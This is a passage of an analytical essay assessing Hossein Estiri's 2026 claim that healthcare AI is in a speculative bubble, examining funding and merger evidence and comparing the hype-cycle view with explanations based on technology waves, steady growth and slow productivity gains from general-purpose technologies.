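Hossein Estiri's June 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine applies hype-cycle reasoning to healthcare. Estiri believes in the technology but compares the AI market to a speculative bubble near its peak. He predicts that when it bursts, hospitals that can test products themselves will be able to continue, while those that bought whatever was fashionable will depend on suppliers that may no longer exist.

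Much of the evidence comes from outside healthcare. Estiri cites a survey in which chief executives said that 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the company. Another source reports that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects in 2025, up from 17% the year before. But 91% of organisations planned to spend more on AI, which suggests that confidence had not collapsed.

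The healthcare figures are more relevant but open to other explanations. Estiri notes that digital health companies completed only 30 Series B funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, compared with more than 60 a year over the previous four years. Series B is the stage when a young company has to show it can grow beyond pilots. At that pace, the full year would have had 40 rounds, a fall of at least a third but not a half. Very large deals made up 39% of all funding, so investors may have been concentrating their money in a few companies instead of withdrawing it.

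Estiri also points to the 2024 merger of the drug discovery companies Recursion and Exscientia, which followed a 78.7% fall in valuation. Together they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without producing an approved drug. But developing a drug commonly takes more than ten years, so this is weak evidence about whether their methods work, and no evidence about software that hospitals use.

The commentary describes the correction as both already under way and still to come, and gives no date or size for it, so almost any fall in funding would seem to confirm the forecast. Its advice does not depend on the forecast, because a hospital is better placed in any market if it can test a product on its own patients and knows when it would switch the product off. One NHS trust had already lost its chest X-ray software when the supplier went bankrupt, without a general crash.

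### Three other explanations

Medical AI may instead come in waves, each with a new technology. Expert systems gave way to CAD, then to Watson and deep learning, and then to language models. On this view, an abandoned technology does not recover, and its successor attracts the same promises and meets the same obstacles. The history of expert systems and CAD fits well. Watson shared one of MYCIN's main problems, hand-written knowledge that specialists had to keep updating. If this pattern holds, language models will also disappoint and be replaced. But the waves overlap, and a new one does not always replace the previous one. The deep learning systems that read mammograms and heart tracings were still gaining users and trial evidence after language models arrived.

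Another possibility is that medical AI is growing slowly and fairly steadily, and looks like a cycle only because expectations are noisy. News coverage follows the most spectacular promises and failures, while ordinary products spread unnoticed. If so, yearly counts of devices, trials and users should keep growing regardless of the headlines, and so far they have. This explanation fits the available counts better than the hype cycle does, but the counts measure only activity. Few of the devices have a trial that measured benefit to patients, so the number of devices could rise steadily without any increase in that benefit.

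A third explanation, from economics, is that general-purpose technologies, which can change work in almost every industry, often take decades to raise productivity because organisations first have to rebuild their work around them. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they redesigned factories around many small motors.

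LungIMPACT, the NHS trial of AI for chest X-rays, resembles the early phase of that history because hospitals sped up one step and left the rest of the patient's path unchanged. If the economists are right, hospitals that reorganise care around a tool should benefit well before those that only install it, and the gains should appear years after the spending. Robert Wachter and Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *JAMA* in 2023 that generative AI could shorten this delay in healthcare, because it is easy to use and hospitals already have electronic records. Topol's contrast between the slow spread of imaging AI and the rapid spread of language models supports their argument that adoption could be faster, but not yet that the benefits will come sooner.

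In its early years, a technology that needs time looks the same as one that does not work. Supporters of the economic explanation can therefore use it to excuse any disappointing result unless they say in advance when the gains should appear and at which hospitals. Schwartz and Hinton both gave dates, so we can measure how far they were wrong.
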